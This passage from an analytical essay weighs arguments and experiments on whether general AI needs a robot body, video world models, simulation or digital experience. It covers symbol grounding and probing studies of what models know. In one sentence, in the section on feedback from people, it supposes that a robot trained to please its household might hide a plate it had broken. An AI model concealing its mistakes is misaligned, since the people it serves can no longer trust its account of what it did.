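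They might well count such practice as embodiment. Their definition covers any system that senses, acts on and learns from its environment, and one of their examples is a router that learns to manage network traffic. They even consider social media recommendation algorithms closer to embodiment than language models are, because those algorithms learn almost entirely from what users do. Under that definition, accepting the argument doesn't require building a robot.

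Robots are still the most direct way to learn about physical causes that nobody has recorded and no simulator reproduces properly, such as how a warped drawer gives way. A robot can also run an experiment when its predictions are uncertain, whereas a model that learns from recordings can learn the result only if someone filmed it. This is the best argument for robots, and its strength depends on how often a general intelligence would need such knowledge.

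The case for humanoid robots doesn't require training to start with robots. Fellous and colleagues point out that infants first build a picture of the world by watching, then learn cause and effect by acting. Paolo and colleagues accept that pretraining on internet data could give an agent a head start. It is hard to measure how much learning by acting adds, because researchers have no agreed way to check whether a system has learned a robust model of the world.

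### The human shape

The arguments so far don't require a robot to have legs or a face. The main argument for a human shape is Karpathy's, that a humanoid can use the doors, stairs and tools people already have. The shape may also help with teaching, because a robot with two arms and five-fingered hands can copy a person's movements fairly directly. Tesla is relying on this. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software team, said that Optimus would begin by watching people perform tasks, according to *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

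The obvious alternative to a humanoid is a wheeled base with two arms and a camera at head height. It doesn't have to balance on two legs, and it can reach most of what matters in a kitchen or a warehouse. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs half as much as a humanoid and can do four-fifths of the same tasks. The same money would then buy twice as much experience, though only of those tasks. The humanoid would be more useful for training only if the remaining fifth, which includes climbing stairs and ladders, provided important experience that the other tasks did not. A cleaning robot in a tall house needs to climb stairs, but it's hard to see why general intelligence would depend on that.

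Hands matter more, and they are the part of the human body that engineers find hardest to reproduce. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk called the hand the main issue. The fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, because they can't heal as human skin does. Musk also said that Tesla has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. A wheeled robot would need equally good hands for the same work, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer either design. But it means a humanoid can't yet use everything made for people, which was the reason for choosing the human shape.

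Not all supporters of embodiment defend humanoids. Fellous and colleagues value robots partly because engineers can try out senses and body plans that no animal has. The Chinese programme extends to drones, cars and household appliances. Defenders of the human shape can answer that nobody knows which tasks will matter, and that one general body, made in huge numbers, could be cheaper than a dozen specialised ones. They may be right, but this is a prediction about manufacturing and doesn't show that intelligence requires a human shape.

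### Feedback from people

Children learn what counts as rude, helpful or finished from how others react. Fellous and colleagues contrast people, who absorb their culture through imitation and reward over a long childhood, with language models, which developers adjust only after pretraining. Paolo and colleagues expect embodied agents to be easier to align with human values, since people already have instincts for guiding children and training pets. They also want an agent to ask for help when it is unsure, as infants do.

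A chatbot gets much of this without a body, because its users correct it, argue with it and tell it when a report missed the point. A robot in the home would also learn from what people don't bother to say. If it put the mugs on a high shelf, it could see someone fetch a chair to reach them the next morning. Over years in one household, it could discover consequences that never come up in conversation. A camera on the kitchen wall would also see the chair, and it costs far less than a humanoid. The robot's advantage over the camera is that it can move the mugs and see whether that helps, which is the earlier argument about acting.

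A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from people's reactions. Paolo and colleagues admit that recommendation systems, which learn from users' behaviour, can encourage addictive habits. A robot that learned mainly to please its household might hide a plate it had broken.

The robots that companies are building now will spend little time with families. Musk wants Optimus to practise in what he calls an Optimus Academy, and Lambert reports that the robot's first outside customers will be companies with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. A Chinese humanoid called Xialan S02, designed for malls and office buildings, will meet more people. Hannas and colleagues write that it recognizes faces, can remember people's ages and where they were last seen, and reportedly reads emotions with a model that tracks lip movements. But brief encounters with strangers in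 a mall are very different from a child's long acquaintance with its family.

### Sales that pay for data

Supporters also expect robots to improve as more are sold. Each robot would work in different surroundings and share what it learned, so the whole fleet would get better and attract more buyers. Hannas and colleagues list this sharing among the theoretical advantages of embodied AI and say it would shorten the path to AGI. They also quote the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, who expects AI to use feedback from countless real-world tasks to improve itself until it surpasses people.

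Tesla already improves its driving software with data from its customers' cars, but Stanciuc notes that it has no comparable fleet of Optimus robots. The cars are also a misleading precedent, because people bought them to drive, so Tesla received data whether or not the software could drive by itself. People have little reason to buy a humanoid that can't yet do useful work, and without buyers the robots won't collect the data needed to make them useful.

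Someone has to pay for the first fleet of robots. Tesla intends to build between 10,000 and 20,000 for its academy, where they would learn by self-play, generating data from their own attempts. Musk compared them to toddlers, who are wobbly at first and learn by playing. In China, public money can cover part of the cost. In Wuhan, for example, the authorities of a high-tech zone and two companies set up a large centre for collecting robot data.

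Once sales begin, the data may still become repetitive. The first jobs are likely to be ones like carrying boxes through warehouses, and thousands of robots doing similar work would learn less each month. The best reply is that a large fleet also meets rare events, such as a box bursting on the stairs, which a laboratory might wait years to see. If the cycle works, it will make robot experience cheaper and more plentiful, but that wouldn't show that general intelligence depends on what the experience contains.

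### Physical work as part of the definition

The remaining argument is about what AGI means. A digital system might write software, direct a research institute and compose good poetry, yet be unable to harvest a field, lay bricks or deliver a parcel. Some supporters say that calling such a system general would be like calling a chess program general. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that to count as general, a machine should have to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, researchers quoted by Hannas and colleagues, write that embodied AI is widely seen as either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition.

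Those are different claims, and only the first depends on how machines learn. An internet-trained model might pass Wozniak's test after a little practice with a borrowed robot, and most of its ability would still have come from internet data. The test is also an odd measure of intelligence in people, since Christy Brown would have had great trouble making the coffee but did not lack general intelligence.

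Supporters can answer that the definition reflects what matters in practice. If an AI could instruct every cook but couldn't lift a pan, kitchens would still need people to do the cooking. That is a good reason to build robots, but it doesn't settle how developers should train the intelligence that controls them.

### Which arguments support "more certain"

Learning by acting is the only direct reason to expect robots to supply something that internet data misses, because recordings can leave out what causes what. This argument favours real robots only where the missing knowledge is physical and simulation gets it wrong. Social feedback adds some support, mostly because a robot can act on what it notices about people. The fact that human intelligence arose in bodies adds very little, because evolution would have produced intelligence in bodies whether or not intelligence needs one.

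Their human shape and growing sales are reasons to think humanoid robots will be useful. Both could indirectly improve the odds of reaching AGI, because a project that earns money can continue for longer, but they don't show that AGI requires robot experience. Counting physical work as part of AGI adds no support, because it makes that experience necessary only by definition.

The case for acting on the physical world is therefore stronger than the case for humanoids that live among people. To defend the latter, supporters would have to show that simulated bodies, wheeled robots and cameras worn by people cannot provide the same experience at lower cost.

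## The case for video, simulation and digital experience without a humanoid body

Several prominent researchers agree with the robot builders that predicting text is not enough for general intelligence, but believe that something cheaper than a humanoid can provide the missing experience. They disagree about what that experience is. Some think it is video, others simulated worlds, and others acting and observing the results, which an agent can do on a computer.

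### LeCun's objection to language

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, ran fundamental AI research at Meta before leaving to found AMI Labs in Paris, according to CNIL's *From language models to world models*. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) asked why AI can write code and pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He answers that a system needs a world model so that it can predict the results of possible actions and choose the best one. Brown University (2026) reports that he wants to train such models on images, video, audio and scientific data, and that he sees language models as essentially a dead end.

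LeCun argues partly from the quantity of data. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* reports his figure of about 30 trillion tokens, or 10^14 bytes, for training a competitive language model, which he treats as nearly all the free text online. Epoch AI's central estimate of usable text is ten times larger. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest language model. That works out at about 1.7 megabytes a second if the child has been awake for 16,000 hours.

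Counting bytes is the weakest part of LeCun's argument. Most of what reaches a child's eyes repeats what was there a moment earlier, whereas people write down what they think is worth saying. LeCun adds that blind children get their data through touch, but touch probably supplies much less of it, and they grow up no less intelligent. His point about what video contains is stronger. Video shows how a wet towel hangs and how far a full cup can tilt before it spills, which few people bother to write down.

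LeCun has a financial interest in being right, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars. His dinner-table example is also slightly dated, given GPT-6 Astra's later results with simulated robots.

### How V-JEPA 2 learns and plans

LeCun helped to build Meta's V-JEPA 2, the best-known example of his approach. JEPA stands for "joint-embedding predictive architecture". *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training, followed by planning.

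The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video. The software divides each clip into small blocks, 16 pixels square and two frames long, and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, or representations, and a second network predicts the representations of the hidden blocks. The correct answers come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. This stops the encoder from giving every block the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial.

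V-JEPA 2 predicts representations of video rather than pixels, so it can leave out details that nobody could predict. In a video of a ball rolling through a field, a model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on the position of each blade of grass, whereas V-JEPA 2 can use that capacity to predict where the ball is going.

Internet video doesn't record the commands that would make a robot move, so the second stage adds robot data. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a tabletop robot with a two-finger gripper, which people operated remotely. That is about one hour of robot video for every 16,000 hours of internet video. Seven numbers describe the gripper's position, its angle and how far it is open, and an action is the change in those numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor learns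 to produce the representation of the next frame from the frames so far and an action. The recordings include failures, and the training data doesn't label which attempts succeeded.

To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. Let z be the representation of the current camera image, g that of the goal, and P(z, a) the predicted representation after a sequence of actions a. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

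‖P(z, a) − g‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. It tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best, draws 800 more near those, and repeats the process for ten rounds. The robot carries out only the first action before the camera takes a new picture and the planner starts again. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds. In one test, the best-scoring move pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as it should have been, an error that replanning can correct.

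Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained on more than a million robot recordings. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
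| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These results support LeCun's claim that video can replace a lot of robot experience, at least for simple tasks. But the researchers helped the planner in the pick-and-place trials by giving it two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. This may be why the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it alone. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

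*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's successor to V-JEPA 2, which had less guidance, only a single photograph of the final state. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded at grasping 67 per cent of the time, at lifting 50 per cent and at pick-and-place 27 per cent. It trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions, over 100 times as much robot experience as V-JEPA 2 had. The vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded at pick-and-place 53 per cent of the time but never completed the lift. The comparison is loose because π0.5 worked from written instructions.

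Zholus and colleagues also measured how the prediction error L falls as developers use more computation C in training:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

A, α and γ are fitted constants, and E is the error that remains however much computation developers add. A curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the errors of the two largest. In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order. Models could reach a position after about 10^20 arithmetic operations of training, get around an obstacle after 10^21 to 10^22, and push an object towards a target only after about 10^22.

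The best models were already close to E, so more computation alone would have improved them little. But training on longer chains of the model's own predictions lowered E. Larger models also improved predictably with a newer video encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, but not with V-JEPA 2.

If LeCun is right, better training on video should keep improving robots even when the amount of robot data stays the same, until a few hours with any new body are enough. Supporters of the robot route expect these gains to run out early, while supporters of the internet route expect general models to do as well without an architecture built for video. Assran and colleagues varied the amount of video but measured the effect only on recognition tests, where going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy by one percentage point.

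Two other experiments suggest what video supplies and what it leaves out. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that a robot model pretrained on videos of people reopened its gripper and tried again after missing an object, whereas π0.5 did not, because its robot recordings contained no second attempts. With ten trials per task, this result is only suggestive. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) adds a limited amount of touch data to video of hands holding objects. Its planner lifted objects in 43 of 50 scenes, compared with 27 for a planner that used V-JEPA 2.1. In one of the failures, the planner without touch data squeezed harder than the test allowed. A camera can't measure force directly, but a sensor that does needn't be on a humanoid.

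### Practising in generated worlds

Video shows an agent what other people did, but the agent needs a simulated world to practise for itself without a robot. Engineers used to write the rules of such worlds by hand, but Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world frame by frame as someone moves through it. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) explains that a user can change the weather or add objects by typing. Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for several minutes, whereas the previous version lost track of anything that had been out of view for about 10 seconds.

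According to The Decoder, DeepMind calls world models a stepping stone to AGI because they could give agents an unlimited supply of places to learn in. The same article lists serious limits: agents can take only a few kinds of action, and simulations of several agents together are unreliable. Google opened a prototype to subscribers in January 2026. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes it as experimental, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie Prototype To Create Model Worlds* reports that sessions last 60 seconds.

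The worlds are also more plausible than accurate. A writer for Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) gave the prototype a 1930s photograph by Dorothea Lange and walked through the scene. When he turned around, he saw a convincing, dusty landscape that Genie had made up.

Invented physics in a simulator does more harm than invented scenery, because it can teach an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose an agent tries 200 ways of gripping a wet glass, of which 20 would really hold it, and the simulator gives the wrong result for 5 per cent of both the good and the bad grips. It shows 19 of the good grips working, along with 9 of the 180 bad ones. The agent therefore learns 28 grips, and 9 of them, or 32 per cent, would drop a real glass. This failure rate is much higher than the simulator's 5 per cent error rate because learning by trial and error selects whatever works in the simulator, including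 grips that work only because of its errors.

Errors also accumulate over time. If each predicted step has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a 50-step prediction has only a 36 per cent chance of being right at every step.

A video generator can perform badly as a planning tool, as Assran and colleagues found when they used Nvidia's Cosmos, trained on 20 million hours of video, to control their robot. The arm reached the right position 80 per cent of the time but never completed a pick-and-place task. Bad physics may not be the only cause, because Cosmos considered only a tenth as many candidate actions as V-JEPA 2 and still needed four minutes to choose each action.

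Developers can reduce the damage by varying the simulated physics, as OpenAI did for its Rubik's Cube hand, or by correcting the simulator with real recordings. They can also use the simulator where plausible results are enough. According to the encyclopedia entry *Genie (AI model)*, the self-driving car company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to create situations that its cars seldom meet.

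Supporters of generated worlds should expect an agent that has practised in enough of them to cope with a real kitchen on its first visit. Supporters of the robot route predict that the agent will still fumble when objects touch, slip or bend. The case for the internet route doesn't depend on the outcome, because its supporters expect to reach AGI without this kind of practice.

### Silver and Sutton on learning from experience

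David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that accurate physics is only part of the difficulty. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that earlier agents mastered simulated games but never carried that success over to the real world, because games have one exact goal and the real world has many vague ones. In their view, language models gained breadth by imitating people but lost the earlier agents' ability to discover things for themselves.

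In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the next agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, and would act on their surroundings as well as talk. Their rewards would come from the results of their actions, and they would plan by predicting those results, without having to reason as people do.

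Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind that had no body. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by attempting proofs and checking them with software.

Rewards matter most to Silver and Sutton's argument. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. An agent that learns from the expert can't discover a good recipe that the expert would reject. They add that an agent trained 5,000 years ago on the human thought of the time might have explained physical events by spirits, and would have needed experiments to learn otherwise. An agent could run experiments by using a computer to control a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory.

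AlphaProof is an unusually favourable case, because proof checkers give quick, clear feedback. Silver and Sutton also propose learning from profits, exam results and carbon dioxide levels, which may take months or years to respond to an agent's actions and have many other causes. Digital agents would then face the same delays as robots. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience involves such delays, and say that the time needed for work such as drug trials may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

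Silver has since taken a more radical approach. Huang and Lin, who invested in his company, Ineffable Intelligence, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it aims to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, with no pretraining. The risk is that such a system will almost never earn a reward, as happened with Karpathy's early web agent. AlphaZero, a later program that Silver worked on, learned Go without human games, but it had a win or a loss to learn from after every game.

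The internet route already includes practice on digital tasks, so it differs from Silver and Sutton's position only in degree. They predict that data from experience will eventually far exceed human data, and that an agent that keeps learning on the job will outperform an equally large model that stops learning at release. Unlike advocates of the robot route, they expect this to happen wherever actions have measurable results, including in software and finance.

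### Ma and Narayanan on grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, turn the case for digital experience into a philosophical argument. They compare five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that any agent with four properties would satisfy all of them:

- **Motivation** means preferring some situations to others. Symbols alone don't provide a ranking, so it has to come from something outside them, which requires grounding.
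- **Prediction** needs no grounding, since language models predict text well from its statistics.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and observing what changes, in surroundings that follow consistent rules.
- **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good results from bad, which again needs grounding, and a way to get more of the good ones.

None of the four requires a physical body, so they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

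They illustrate this with an imaginary language-model agent that runs on a server. It can browse the internet, keep files as a memory and write its own tools. A cooperative person gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline, then follows its instructions, for example by transferring money or getting past a website's check for bots. The agent has to come up with all the ideas. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare what each earns, and expand the more profitable business.

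The example shows clearly what digital grounding could look like, since a payment either arrives or doesn't. It is weaker as proof because Ma and Narayanan assume the agent works as well as possible, and whether anyone can build such an agent is part of the dispute. The agent also relies on the helper to act physically for it. Some of the disagreement with supporters of embodiment is only about what the word means. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, whereas this agent would count as embodied under Paolo and colleagues' broader definition.

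Physical intuition is a harder problem for them. They reply that an agent can be intelligent without it, as long as it masters its own environment. But one of their five definitions requires success in a *wide range* of environments, and an agent that understands only websites may not qualify. AGI has a similar requirement, because even desk jobs such as designing kitchens depend on knowing how objects behave.

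Their second reply is that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, given enough data and computation. They point out that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal without loss, but this applies only to signals that someone has measured. Sampling can't recover the pressure on a fingertip if nobody recorded it. They also concede that learning from a body would be far more efficient and "may be the only tractable way".

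Ma and Narayanan therefore predict that a model that only predicts text will lack some understanding of causes until it can act, unless text alone turns out to supply grounding, which they leave open. They also predict that a digital agent can gain that understanding without ever controlling a robot. However, they expect AI to arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent digital world is so hard to build. They suggest that a body is the quicker way to intelligence but not the only one, which is nearly the reverse of the usual claim that robots are slower but more certain.

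## What a system without a body can learn about the physical world

Ma and Narayanan left open whether text alone could ground a model's words. If it can, internet data may be enough for AGI, at least for desk work. Philosophers and linguists have made two well-known arguments that text alone cannot do this. Researchers can now test parts of both by examining what models have learned about places, colours, textures and movements without experiencing them.

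### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean something to the computer, and not only to the people who read them. He compared its situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A learner who looks up the word for "horse" finds only more Chinese words, defined by still more Chinese words, and never connects any of them to actual horses.

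Harnad thought the problem could be solved if a system had a small set of basic symbols tied to its senses, so that it could recognize the things they name. It could then combine those symbols to make new ones. For example, a system that could recognize horses and stripes would understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", without ever having seen one.

If Harnad is right, a system that can define its symbols only with other symbols doesn't mean anything by them, though its answers could still be correct. His remedy is to give the system senses, which a camera might provide, so the argument doesn't show that it needs arms and legs.

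The argument may not apply to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and that his own solution combined such a program with a neural network. But the philosopher John Searle's earlier Chinese room argument also covers neural networks. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written rules, and concluded that no computer understands a language merely by computing. According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), this doesn't follow, because the whole system of man, rules and records might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, although anyone who thinks it does still has to explain how.

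*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) proposes that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. The words in a large enough dictionary form a pattern of links, and swapping almost any two words would change that pattern. "Sun", for instance, is linked to morning, heat and shadows in a way that no other word is.

The same patterns in text can fit more than one possible world. Almost every sentence that anyone has written about left and right would also be true in a mirror image of our world. Most people there would write with what we call the left hand, but they would call it the right. A system trained only on text could therefore know every ordinary fact about left and right and still not know which way to turn. A single labelled photograph would supply the missing information.

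### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a claim that is easier to test. They use "form" for the observable marks and sounds of a language, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to get across. One pair in M might match the words "open the window" with the wish that someone open a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. The training data of a text-only model contains members of E but none of I, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn M from any amount of text.

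They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can imitate B convincingly in small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

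If Bender and Koller's argument is sound, a model cannot learn which things its words refer to by predicting text, and a sensitive enough test will reveal the failure. The argument would not show that a model needs a body, because Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether each message achieved its purpose.

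They also imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asking it to run a program. They expect it to fail, because nothing in its training shows what programs do. But they admit that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with the correct outputs. A learner that could interpret the tests would have partial grounding. The internet contains many informal equivalents, such as a recipe followed by complaints that the cake sank, so a system can learn more from it than from the islanders' cable.

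Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have something new to say and the octopus would have to memorise an infinite number of replies. This assumes that the octopus memorises, whereas a system that compresses text does better by learning general rules. Models since GPT-2 have given sensible advice about bears and sticks, but their success doesn't refute the argument, because most of them have also trained on images and practised tasks that give feedback.

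The argument is also hard to refute. Bender and Koller say that machine translation learned from unpaired texts would seem to contradict them if it became as accurate as translation learned from matched sentences. But they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. If supporters can treat every success that way, the argument can't be used to predict behaviour, which is all that matters if AGI is defined by the work a system can do.

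Their argument is stronger for children. They cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television. The television supplied pictures as well as speech, so a lack of visual input does not explain the difference. The experiment may be weak evidence about machines, which can process far more television than an infant can watch.

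### Maps inside text-trained models

The octopus knows which words go together and nothing else. Researchers can check whether a real model is in the same position by using a linear probe. They give the model the names of many cities and record its internal activations for each one, a list h of several thousand numbers. They then use some of the cities to fit a simple formula for latitude,

latitude ≈ w · h + b

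where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and test it on cities they left out. If the formula works, the activations contain something like a map. The formula is too simple to have worked out the geography by itself.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) summarises the earlier work. Gurnee and Tegmark recovered coordinates in space and time from language models, and other groups recovered the positions of pieces in a board game. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues showed that text alone could reveal part of the structure of human colour perception, such as orange lying between red and yellow. These results refuted the simplest version of the octopus story, because the models had learned relations among places and colours as well as among words.

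It is less clear how much of the physical world a model could learn this way, because no written description gives the position of everything in, for example, a kitchen. Maps are easier to reconstruct from text because people often mention neighbouring cities together. Board games are easier still, since a list of moves determines the position of every piece.

A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Chlapanis and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into simpler features, and found features that tracked human ideas of sensation, movement and social life. When they strengthened one of these features, the model mentioned more properties of that kind.

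### How models and people rate words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. Seven of the rating scales covered general qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easily people can imagine something. Six covered sensation, such as how far people experience a thing by smell, and five covered movement of body parts such as the hands or torso.

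The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked them what people experience. The study therefore measures knowledge about human experience, and a model might have that knowledge without any experience of its own.

GPT-3.5, which had trained only on text, agreed with people about as well as individual people agreed with each other on four of the seven general scales. PaLM, a text-only model from Google, did so on two. Neither did so on any of the eleven scales for sensation and movement. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for how concrete or abstract each word was.

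These models date from 2023, but Xu and colleagues found much the same with DeepSeek-V3, a later Chinese model. They suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people write less about how they move, or because movement concepts depend on doing the movements. Fuller descriptions or video could help if the first explanation is right, but would not help much if the second is.

#### Colour knowledge in people born blind

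People who have never seen colour are a natural comparison for a system without a body. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight understood and responded to colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people. Colour is a good test because nobody can feel or hear it. A blind person can learn the shape of a banana by holding one, but has to learn from other people that it is yellow.

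Language can therefore teach much of what one missing sense would, but it may not be able to replace all the senses at once. The people in these studies could touch, hear and move, and like Helen Keller, they added everything they learned from language to an existing knowledge of objects. Knowing about colour is also different from seeing it. Someone who cannot see colour might know that ripe strawberries are red and unripe ones pale green, yet need another way to pick out the ripe ones.

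#### Correcting a model with human ratings

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a specific task. They trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 concepts. For each pair of words, they calculated how much the ratings differed, then compared the model's pattern of differences with the human one. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the two patterns from 0.19 to 0.72.

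The model improved without a robot. It might already have had the knowledge and learned how to express it, or it might have copied bodily judgements that people supplied. The evidence for the first explanation is that training on Dutch words raised the correlation on English words to 0.58. The match for movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory questions in a question-and-answer format, its ratings of individual words hardly improved. This is evidence against the first explanation, because deep knowledge of what things feel like should have carried over better.

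#### What models mention without prompting

Newer models still differ from people when they aren't told what to rate. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotion and internal states, social content, and plain word association, then calculated how closely each word's mix of categories matched the human mix. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two groups of people would reach about 0.97, but no model exceeded 0.37.

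The models gave too many word associations and too few feelings. Their answers were more like one another's than like people's, and larger models did no better. Some of the gap may come from translation, since the original words were German, but a second experiment with different words gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91.

Performance improved sharply when the researchers named the qualities they wanted. When rating 751 nouns on scales such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model scored 0.76, while people would score about 0.89. Larger models did better. The models have learned most of what people associate with these words but don't produce it in the way people do.

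AGI doesn't have to make the same word associations as a person. A system might associate "comfort" only with synonyms and still design a comfortable kitchen. But it would be a worse designer if it accounted for a cook's sore back only when the client mentioned it.

### Describing, predicting and controlling

None of these studies required a model to predict or change anything physical. People often say a system "understands physics" when they mean one of three abilities: describing how things behave, predicting what will happen in a scene, or controlling a body well enough to get the intended result.

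Take a ladder that leans against a smooth wall. If μ is the friction coefficient between the ladder's feet and the floor, the ladder stays up when its angle θ to the floor satisfies

tan θ ≥ 1 / (2μ)

On a dry floor with μ = 0.5, the ladder needs an angle of at least 45 degrees. On a wet one with μ = 0.3, it needs about 59 degrees. A ladder at 50 degrees would stand on the dry floor and slide on the wet one.

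A model can learn this formula from a textbook, and a good one can derive it. To predict whether the ladder in a photograph will slide, the model also has to estimate the ladder's angle and notice that the tiles are wet. To put the ladder up, a robot has to carry it without hitting the ceiling light, feel the feet start to slip, and move them before the ladder falls. Physical skill can also exist without the ability to explain it. A cat can land on its feet but can't describe how, and most cyclists can't explain how they steer.

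The evidence on current models is uneven across description, prediction and control. For description, the rating studies are weak evidence because a sensory rating isn't a physical explanation, but the best models' results in mathematics suggest that they could handle a formula like this one easily. For prediction and control, *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) describes models such as GPT-5.1 as excellent at breaking a task into steps, but likely to overlook physical constraints and poor at adapting to feedback from their surroundings. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of GPT-5.1, but even Astra rarely succeeds with dexterous hands.

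Comparisons with people are harder to find than scores for models alone. *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), a university news article, describes one. People who see moving dots placed on a walker's body immediately recognize someone walking, while AI systems may take the dots for a constellation. The article names no model and gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether newer models have closed it. ARC-AGI-3 has a proper human baseline, but its worlds have no friction, weight or hidden forces.

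A better test would give people and models three tasks involving the same ladder. They would first answer written questions about it, then watch a video that stops just before the ladder slides or holds and predict which happens, and finally put the ladder up, with the models controlling a robot whose hands are good enough for the job. High scores on the questions but low scores on the video would suggest that something is missing from text. If models predicted well but couldn't put the ladder up, they might lack practice with forces, or the robot might be too slow.

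*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a review of language in embodied agents, finds that researchers sometimes use evidence for one property to support a stronger claim. A robot's ability to explain its plan in words doesn't show that the words are connected to the objects around it, and a model that controls motors directly isn't necessarily better grounded than one that only plans. To show that language contributed to a success, researchers need a comparison that tests the role they think it played. For example, they could keep the camera images the same, change which object the robot is told to fetch, and see whether it fetches the new one.

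### Does the gap show that a body is necessary?

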